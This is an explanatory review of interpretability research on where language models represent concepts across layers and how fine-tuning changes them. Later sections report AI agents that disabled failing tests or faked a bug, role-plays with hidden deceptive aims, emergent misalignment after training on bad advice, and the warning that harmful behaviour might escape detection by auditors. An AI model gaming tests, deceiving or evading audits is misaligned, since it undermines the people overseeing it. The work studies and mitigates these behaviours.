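The swaps so far have used directions supplied by the lens. To check whether those directions are special, Gurnee's team built a separate probe for each concept. For China, they averaged the model's state over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this probe into a verbalizable part, which lies in the J-space (made here from 25 J-lens vectors), and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounts for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance.

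They then repeated the swap on 90 two-step prompts, using one part at a time.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The verbalizable part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 6% |

Swapping only the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, mostly because later layers could still derive the new concept from it and write that concept back into the verbalizable part. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, success fell to 6% (last row), so the remainder has little influence of its own on these questions.

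A probe can therefore identify a concept accurately from the large share of the state that has little effect on the answer. This may partly explain why ablating Davide and Collovà's probe direction corrected no answers, although their model and task were different.

### Three bands of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the pattern of similarities among J-lens vectors changes near 38% and 92% of the way through the network, dividing the layers into an early block, a long middle block, and a short final one. Gurnee's team found this by comparing layers in pairs, checking whether vectors that were similar to each other at one layer were also similar at the other. Other measurements change at about the same depths.

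| Measurement | Before about 38% of depth | From 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| How strongly the reading favours a few tokens | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How long one top token persists across nearby positions | Little more than chance | Longest | Close to chance again |
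| How many dimensions the J-lens vectors spread over | Few | Most | Slightly more |
| How much the next MLP amplifies them, relative to random directions | About 1 time | Up to about 10 times | Falls again |

In the middle band, the lens shows concepts that persist from one token to the next, and the next layers respond strongly to these concepts. In the last band, it mostly shows the token the model is about to output. The researchers call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes share information through a common store.

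All these measurements depend on the lens, which might simply work badly in early layers. To test this, the team ran an experiment that does not need a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here α runs from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). In early layers, the state moved smoothly along the line from its pure-B value to its pure-A value as α increased. In layers from about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to the B end and then jumped to the A end as α increased, as if it represented only one country at a time.

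This supports the lower boundary, though the jump became sharper gradually, between about 21% and 42% of the depth, rather than at a single point. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, which makes the blocks look more distinct, and found smoother transitions in some other models. They chose the upper boundary by inspecting the measurements and have no independent definition of where the workspace ends.

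A concept can also have different roles within the middle band. Gurnee's team gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that hinted at a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. They ablated the J-lens vector for "France" at different depths. Ablating it between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it between 38% and 54% barely affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. An auditor who ran only the naming test would have concluded that the earlier representation did nothing.

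### Attribution graphs

Lens swaps test one suspected concept at a time. Researchers can use attribution graphs to look for the steps between a prompt and its answer without first listing candidate concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs.

Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features are artificial neurons. Each reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. As a result, a feature often responds to one recognisable idea, such as Texas.

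The substitute is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder produced the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts, from a set that left out easy predictions. For any particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing error back at each layer. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at the values from the real run. Features then affect one another linearly, and the strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

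A = a_s × w

where a_s is how active feature s is and w is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. The resulting graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute model may reach the same output in a different way. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

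Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

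This evidence comes from the same company as the lens swaps, and several researchers worked on both, but this work used different tools and an older model. Both methods indicate that each model represents an intermediate place and uses it in later steps.

In the Dallas graph, some of the support for "Austin" also comes from Dallas without passing through Texas, as might happen if the model had memorised the association. Shortcuts like this could explain some of the failed swaps on the 50 two-step questions, because changing the intermediate concept would leave the direct route in place.

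The graphs can also show which token position matters. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a rhyming couplet about a carrot and found features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" at the line break before the second line. Changing those features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. They say the method gives satisfying insight about a quarter of the time across all kinds of prompt, so the published examples are selected successes.

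### Two-step tasks on open models

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar order in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They designed 15 tasks that each combine two operations. In one, the model must find a word's opposite and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contains five worked examples but never gives the intermediate answer, "slow".

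In logit lens readings, intermediate answers ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answers overtook them a few layers later. This fits the pattern in Claude, though this evidence comes only from lens readings.

Another experiment blocked the models' attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the block started very early, the models could not work out the task. If it started somewhat later, they often gave the intermediate answer, which is the result of a single operation, and if it started later still, they gave the final answer. Accuracy on the intermediate answer fell as accuracy on the final answer rose, forming an X on the graph. The models had therefore picked up one operation from the examples before the other.

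Yang and colleagues also tested whether the two operations had separate, reusable representations. They took the average state from prompts for the combined task and inserted it into prompts for one of the operations alone, with no examples. They scored the result as

strength = (patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A score of 1 means that the inserted state was as useful as five worked examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average over six representative tasks was 0.66, but two operations within the same task could score very differently. The state for "opposite, then capitalise" scored 0.92 for finding opposites and only 0.24 for capitalising. In a task that required the first letter of the last item in a list, the earlier operation was the weaker one, with 0.29 for choosing the item and 1.01 for finding its first letter.

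The researchers chose tasks whose steps are clearly different and therefore easier to separate. The results were less clear-cut for 69 realistic instructions that combined several constraints. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, compliance with formatting rules rose sharply when the model could read the rules up to layers 17–20. Compliance with rules about tone or content improved more gradually across the network.

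Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied the later part of this process with multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, they used the logit lens to rank the answer letters at each layer of four instruction-tuned models. The top-ranked letter was correct about as often as a random guess until a certain layer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of common-sense questions then jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and was 86% at the output. The jump came 56% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 80% of the way through in a Granite model. Fine-tuning did not move it in the two models where this was tested.

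Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret this layer as the point where the model commits to an answer. But their lens tracks only the letters, so the jump may instead show where the model converts an answer it already has into a letter. The jump was less sharp when the options had Roman numerals than when they had letters or ordinary numbers, which supports this reading. If so, a test of the letters would miss an answer the model reached several layers earlier.

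### Tasks that bypass the concept

Models can also use information without relying on the form they can verbalize. For example, Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage in Spanish despite the swap to "French". Gurnee's team also tested questions that depend on the language indirectly. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the team inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, the model detected the change of language with or without the swap.

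In another experiment, the researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across 11 passages.

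In a broader experiment, the researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Translation and summarisation became much worse, and the ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5. On mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

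Gurnee's team conclude that models need the verbalizable concepts to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, but not for more automatic tasks. The researchers cannot yet predict whether a new task will need them. They also warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic enough to bypass these concepts, so an auditor could find nothing suspicious in a harmful model's lens readings.

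### When the last layers lose the right answer

A model may compute the right result and still not output it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting in open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models usually answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

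The models nevertheless had information about the count. Linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that were not in the probes' training data. They worked even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Some of the information was lost by the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy at that position stayed below 80% at every layer.

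Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The gap widened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4% of the lost probability to the second-to-last MLP, 9% to the final layer's attention and 8% to its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

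They describe these components as suppressing the correct answer, but the measurement does not fully establish that. They measured the gap between the wrong and correct answers only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to be ahead by the end. The gap would also widen if the last layers promoted "1" and left the correct number alone. Activation patching adds some support, because restoring one late attention head in Qwen to its state from a correct run made the answer worse. A more direct test would be to ablate the last MLP and see whether the correct count returns.

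The multiple-choice study contains a small example of the same problem. On 100 graduate-level questions, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct letter first 41% of the time at layer 23 but only 32% of the time at the output. An auditor who read the answer at layer 23 would have overestimated how often the model answers correctly, and one who looked only at the output would have missed that the correct letter ranked first at layer 23 on some questions the model got wrong.

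## Which layers fine-tuning changes

Researchers compare the model before and after training to find out whether fine-tuning changed a concept, its readout or both. They may measure how much each layer's weights or internal states changed, or how much the new behaviour depends on the change at that layer. The layer that ranks highest on one measure may not rank highest on another.

### Weights, states and behaviour

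Suppose training alters only layer 5 of a 32-layer model. Comparing the weights before and after training shows a difference only at layer 5, but comparing the internal states shows differences from layer 5 onwards, because the residual stream carries the change forward and later layers respond to it. The difference may be largest at layer 32, even though that layer's weights haven't changed. To test whether the change to layer 5 causes the new behaviour, a researcher could restore the layer's old weights and check whether the behaviour disappears.

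Researchers usually measure weight change as the distance between the old and new matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This distance counts changes in all directions equally, but a small change in a direction that strongly affects later layers can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

For states, a common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run the same texts through both models and save the states at one layer. Within each model, they subtract the average state from every state and take the dot product of each pair. This gives a table K that records which texts have similar states. CKA then compares the two tables:

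CKA = Σ(K_before × K_after) / √(ΣK_before² × ΣK_after²)

Each sum runs over all entries in the table. CKA stays close to 1 if the pattern of similarities between texts is the same before and after training, for example if two recipes still have similar states and a tax question still has a very different one. A lower value means that training changed which texts have similar states.

CKA misses some changes. Rotating all the states together doesn't affect it, because every dot product stays the same, but later layers might respond to the rotated states quite differently. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't affect CKA either, because the calculation subtracts the average. If training pushed a layer's state towards a hostile character by the same amount on every prompt, CKA at that layer would still be 1.

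### States change most near the output

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B. They trained each model separately on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The models' internal states changed most in the last tenth of the network, where their similarity to the states before fine-tuning, measured by CKA, fell to between about 0.7 and 0.9.

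General instruction tuning produces a similar pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four sizes of the open model OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. These values are not directly comparable with those from Li's team, because Zhao's team averaged the states over the tokens in each text, while Li's team used a separate state for every token.

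Zhao's team measured how far weights moved in a separate fine-tuning run. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last one. They measured only the attention matrices, so the figures leave out the MLPs, which hold most of each layer's weights.

The late layers therefore seem to change more than the others by both measures. But some of the late drop in CKA could come from changes that began in earlier layers, as in the layer-5 example, and neither study separates these from changes that began in the late layers.

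In one case, the changes from fine-tuning fit the late layers' role in producing the answer. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five languages and found that the middle layers used largely the same features for all of them, while features specific to one language appeared mainly in early and late layers. They then fine-tuned a 12-layer model on German, Arabic or Chinese and updated its transcoder to match. The features that changed most were in the late layers, and the changed features in the last layer made words in the trained language more likely.

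This looks like a change in how the model turns shared concepts into output. Harrasse and colleagues also set one language's late features to zero and added another's, which showed that these features influence which language the model outputs. But they did not undo the fine-tuning layer by layer, so they have not shown that the improvement depends only on the late changes.

### Do models rely on the layers that changed most?

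To answer this, Li's team scored every connection between components of their fine-tuned models. They used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. For a film review, they masked the most telling word, so that "a sometimes tedious film" lost the word "tedious". The score for a connection is

score = |average of (gradient × change in activation)|

The change in activation is how much masking changes the signal on that connection, and the gradient is how quickly the model's preference for the right answer changes with that signal. As a check, the researchers replaced the signals on the top 400 connections with those from the masked run. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% when they did the same to 400 random connections.

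The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the correlation between change and importance as weak but do not give a coefficient. Their importance scores also don't isolate the effects of training, because a component can score highly if the base model already used it for the task, even if fine-tuning didn't change it.

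To test the effect of the changes more directly, the researchers identified components that were important for two unrelated tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation, and froze them while training a model on one of the tasks. In all nine cases, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Changes to the shared components therefore caused some of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to performance on the other task.

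Zhao's team swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, replacing the first fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. The team noted a similar pattern across datasets and models. But the largest of these changes amounts to three answers in a thousand, so these results are weak evidence about which layers matter.

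Their stronger evidence comes from dividing each OLMo 2 model into five equal blocks and adding LoRA corrections only to chosen blocks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained only the second block, from 20% to 40% of the model's depth, and 28% when they trained all five. The best choice of blocks also beat full-depth training in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, but by only 3 percentage points. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the winning blocks differed between models and the researchers picked them after seeing the scores.

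Training only the layers nearest the output worked badly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 19% for training all of them. When the researchers divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten blocks and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, training the fifth block gave the highest accuracy, 47.7%, and training the last gave the lowest, 38.2%. Li's team also found the largest changes in state in the last tenth of the layers.

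These results are compatible. Zhao's restricted training shows that a model can learn these tasks well from changes to its middle layers alone, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer and may improve the model in a different way.

### Where models represent instructions

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for where a model stores an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions, including some trained with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimisation. They saved the model's state at the instruction's final punctuation mark, before it had read the adjective. Then they ran the model on the adjective with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and patched the saved state into the filler's position at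 one or two layers.

If the correct answer moved up the model's ranking, the saved state must have contained usable information about the instruction. The researchers measured the improvement in the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

For several simple tasks, the best results involved patching early layers. In the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers, patching layer 3 alone improved the antonym score by 0.14, and no pair of layers did better. On the question of whether an animal can fly, the best pair was layers 3 and 7, which improved the score by 0.05. Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time could underestimate both.

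The instruction can also be in later layers. On three of four harder tasks, including counting objects and recognising sarcasm, the best layers in the post-trained 1-billion-parameter models were 12 to 15. Across tasks, the model represents the instruction before it reads the question, but the layers where it does so vary.

Bigoulaeva's team traced the paths that carry information from the instruction to the answer. For three of the simple tasks, the same attention heads were active in the first four layers, and different heads became active later. The team concludes that the base model can already form the instruction state, and that instruction tuning teaches later layers to choose a pathway based on that state, which would be a change in readout.

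The patching results support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. On the flying question, patching improved the base model's score by up to 0.17, more than three times the gain in the fine-tuned model, so the base model's later layers could already make some use of an instruction state.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different measures. CKA includes changes inherited from earlier layers, attribution scores include abilities that existed before training, and restricted training shows only where a change would be enough to produce the behaviour. To attribute a new behaviour to a changed concept, researchers need to identify the concept, show that training changed it, and then undo the change.

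### Concepts that post-training adds while the model reads

Gurnee's team did the first two of these by applying the Jacobian lens to a production Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and says that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The team read the state about 58% of the way through the layers at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything.

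| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | safely, safe, maximum | pain, now, feels |
| 8,000 mg | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING | pain, now, feels |

At this word, the post-trained model represents an assessment of the dose, while the base model represents only the surrounding text. The base model also has the concept of danger, because it gives similar answers when it responds. Post-training seems to have changed when the concept becomes active.

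The same thing happened with nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical, such as preserving a relative's letters. Both models represented words like "sorry" and "grief" when writing their replies, but the post-trained model represented them much more strongly than the other did while reading the user's message. An auditor comparing the two models only at the start of the reply could miss this difference.

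These readings don't establish that the model uses the early assessment. If the researchers fitted a separate lens to each model, differences between the two models' later layers could also have affected the readings, though they would not easily explain why only the post-trained model's reading changed with the dose.

Another experiment shows that a new mid-layer concept may have little visible effect. Gurnee's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced its answer to begin with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readings, far more than in the base model. Yet Sonnet went on to argue for the forced option 88% of the time and ended its turn 11% of the time. By contrast, when the researchers forced it to begin with a factual error, it almost always corrected itself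 or stopped.

### Training a model on reflections it will not be asked for

Gurnee's team developed counterfactual reflection training to test whether new concepts in a model's middle layers can improve its behaviour. They applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps.

1. They took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's training environments, let the model begin each task, and stopped it at a random turn. In some transcripts it had already done something wrong, such as disabling a failing test.
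2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the original model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of a few paragraphs that applied them to the task.
4. They removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone. Only the words of the reflection counted towards the training loss.

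When the model writes a reflection, its attention heads read the states at earlier positions in the transcript. Training can therefore make the right reflection more likely by changing what the model represents as it processes the transcript. Those representations might then influence its behaviour even when nobody asks for a reflection, although the model was never trained directly to behave better on the tasks.

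The researchers tested this without the reflection question. One benchmark had 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and the model had to write a progress summary. The other had 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

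After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readings for these prompts. The researchers then ablated the lens vectors for such words in the middle band of layers, covering 176 tokens for the first benchmark and 63 for the second.

| Mean dishonesty score | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
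| Faked bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aims | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the faked bugs, ablating the new concepts removed most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, so those concepts were responsible for most of the gain. The second result is weaker evidence of their role. Ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the original model's by 0.10. With the concepts ablated in both, the trained model's score was still lower by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before. Most of its advantage there must come from something else, such as concepts outside the researchers' list or changes in the readout.

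Even on the first benchmark, the experiment doesn't show which weights changed. Earlier layers could have learned to write the ethical concepts into the residual stream, or the middle layers could have learned to compute them. Auditors can still use the finding that training altered concepts at an identifiable depth and that the model's honesty depended on those concepts.

### Mid-layer directions behind emergent misalignment

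Fine-tuning can also have harmful effects through the middle layers. Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on incorrect advice has the same effect. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance tips suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

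Wang's team studied the model's middle layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They compared the activity of 2.1 million of these directions, called features, before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

The researchers gave the name "toxic persona" to the feature with the strongest effect, which normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned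 ones to near their original rates.

The toxic persona feature can also reveal a problem before the model's behaviour does. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was malicious or incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Bad answers appeared when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was incorrect. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning changes a mid-layer concept, but Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for and did not compare the middle layer with others.

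Restoring part of the base model's computation tests more directly whether the behaviour depends on the change. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they picked the five attention heads that moved the state at layer 23 furthest towards misalignment. Three heads, one at layer 18 and two at layer 21, were among the top five in all three models.

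They then replaced the outputs of each model's five heads with the outputs those heads had before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Much of the misalignment therefore depended on changes in the output of a few heads near the middle of the network. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The researchers also searched only attention heads before layer 23, so MLPs or later layers may also have changed in ways that matter. The experiment doesn't show that the heads' own weights were the cause, because a head's output also changes when its input from earlier layers changes.

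*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared interventions on weights with interventions on states. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the response was identical, the average difference between the states reflected who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf used these differences to define a small set of persona directions at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48, about 38% to 63% of the way through the model.

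Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the model's states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The fine-tuned model also gave no bad advice in the training domain, so the intervention may have stopped it from learning to give bad advice at all, rather than only stopping that behaviour from generalising.

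Applying the same restriction to the weight updates had no effect. Misalignment was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. This comparison is imperfect because the weight experiment trained fewer types of matrix. But in models that were already misaligned, the persona directions made up only 0.3% of the weight change by size, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. An auditor who looked for the largest weight changes could easily overlook the concept that drove the behaviour.

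The timing of an intervention also matters. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the states of a model that had already finished the harmful training, misalignment fell by only about 36%. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes in the network, or the intervention may be too weak to block it. If an auditor ablates a suspected concept in a finished model and most of the bad behaviour remains, that concept may still have been essential when the model learned the behaviour.

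## Whether a late change works without the earlier one

Suppose an auditor restores the original late layers of the model that refuses questions about bleach, and the refusals stop. The refusals must then depend on the fine-tuned late layers, but they may depend on the fine-tuned earlier layers too. If the fine-tuned late layers would also produce refusals on top of the base model's earlier layers, the late change is self-contained. If they need the fine-tuned earlier layers, the change is dependent, and an auditor who examines only the late layers will miss part of the mechanism.

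### The four-cell test

Zhou separates the two cases by combining parts of two models. At a chosen boundary layer, the base model B and its fine-tuned descendant D each supply an upstream state (U_B or U_D) and a late stack (L_B or L_D), which makes four combinations. In each one, Zhou measures the margin between two candidate tokens:

Y(U, L) = logit of t⁺ − logit of t⁻

Here t⁺ is the token that the fine-tuned model prefers and t⁻ is the one that the base model prefers. The effect of installing the fine-tuned late stack is

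Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) after the base model's state, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) after the fine-tuned model's state.

The difference between these differences is the interaction:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the late change works about equally well after either state. If C is positive, it works better after the fine-tuned model's own earlier layers.

Zhou chooses the tokens by having each model continue the same prompt with its most probable tokens until the two models' tokens first differ. Each hybrid run then replaces the state at every position, and the late stack computes its own attention from there. All four combinations share the same final normalisation and unembedding, so a difference in those parts can't produce an interaction.

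Zhou applied the test to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, placing the boundary about 60% of the way through the layers. On average, the instruction-tuned late stack added 0.759 logits to the margin after the base model's state and 2.439 after its own, so

C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680

The first figure corresponds to roughly doubling the odds of the instruction-tuned model's token over the base model's, and the second to multiplying them by about 11. The late change kept just under a third of its effect when applied to the base model's state. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral. Installing the new late stack moved the instruction-tuned model's token to the top of the ranking in 22% of cases when applied to the base model's state, and in 51% when applied to the instruction-tuned model's state.

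The formula treats the earlier and later halves of the network symmetrically, so a positive C means that each half's change has more effect when the other half is changed too. The test can therefore show that the two changes work together, but not which of them contains the concept.

*The Convergence Gap*, an earlier study by Zhou, made a rougher version of the same comparison. It measured how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Moving instruction-tuned late MLPs into base models increased that distance near the end of the network by 0.34 nats, while moving base late MLPs into instruction-tuned models reduced it by 0.51. Swapping late MLPs had more effect than swapping early or middle ones, but the instruction-tuned late MLPs again had more effect in their own model than in the base model.

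### Mathematics tuning and instruction tuning

A large late change does not necessarily need more support from earlier layers than a small one. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late stack added 3.43 logits on mathematics prompts after the base model's state and 3.28 after OpenMath2's own. The difference between these, the interaction, was about −0.15, which is not reliably different from zero. By this measure, the late change works without the earlier one, and the base model's earlier layers already supply what it needs.

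Zhou compared OpenMath2 with six other descendants of the same base model on 1,400 prompts of many kinds.

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, and the interaction grew at each stage. The stages differ in their data as well as their methods, so this doesn't show that preference training in particular creates dependence.

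Further training does not always create this interaction. When Zhou continued pretraining the same base model on code or biomedical text, the interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018, respectively, although both models had improved in their subject. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical model's interaction reached +0.28, which an auditor who tested only general prompts would have missed.

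### The same answers, requested in words or in codes

Released models differ in too many ways to show what makes a late change depend on an earlier one. Zhou therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give answers in four formats: plain text, reversed text, JSON and XML. In one version of the training, the prompts requested the format in ordinary words, while in the other they used an invented code such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. Both versions used the same questions, target answers and number of training steps. After either version, the models used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, and the weight updates were similar in size.

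Zhou repeated each training run with three random seeds.

| Base model and seed | C with plain words | C with codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

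The average shift was +5.56 logits for Qwen and +4.18 for Llama. Zhou suggests that a base model already forms a usable representation when it reads "answer in JSON", so a new late stack can work from that. The base model has no such representation for "::DAX::", so the earlier layers have to learn what the code means. A secret trigger phrase in a backdoored model is similar to an invented code in this respect, but the experiment tested only harmless formats.

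The finding concerns the shift in C, not its sign. Two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had negative interactions, so their late stacks had more effect after the base state than after the trained one. This could happen if either trained half is enough to favour the right token, because adding the other half then has little further effect.

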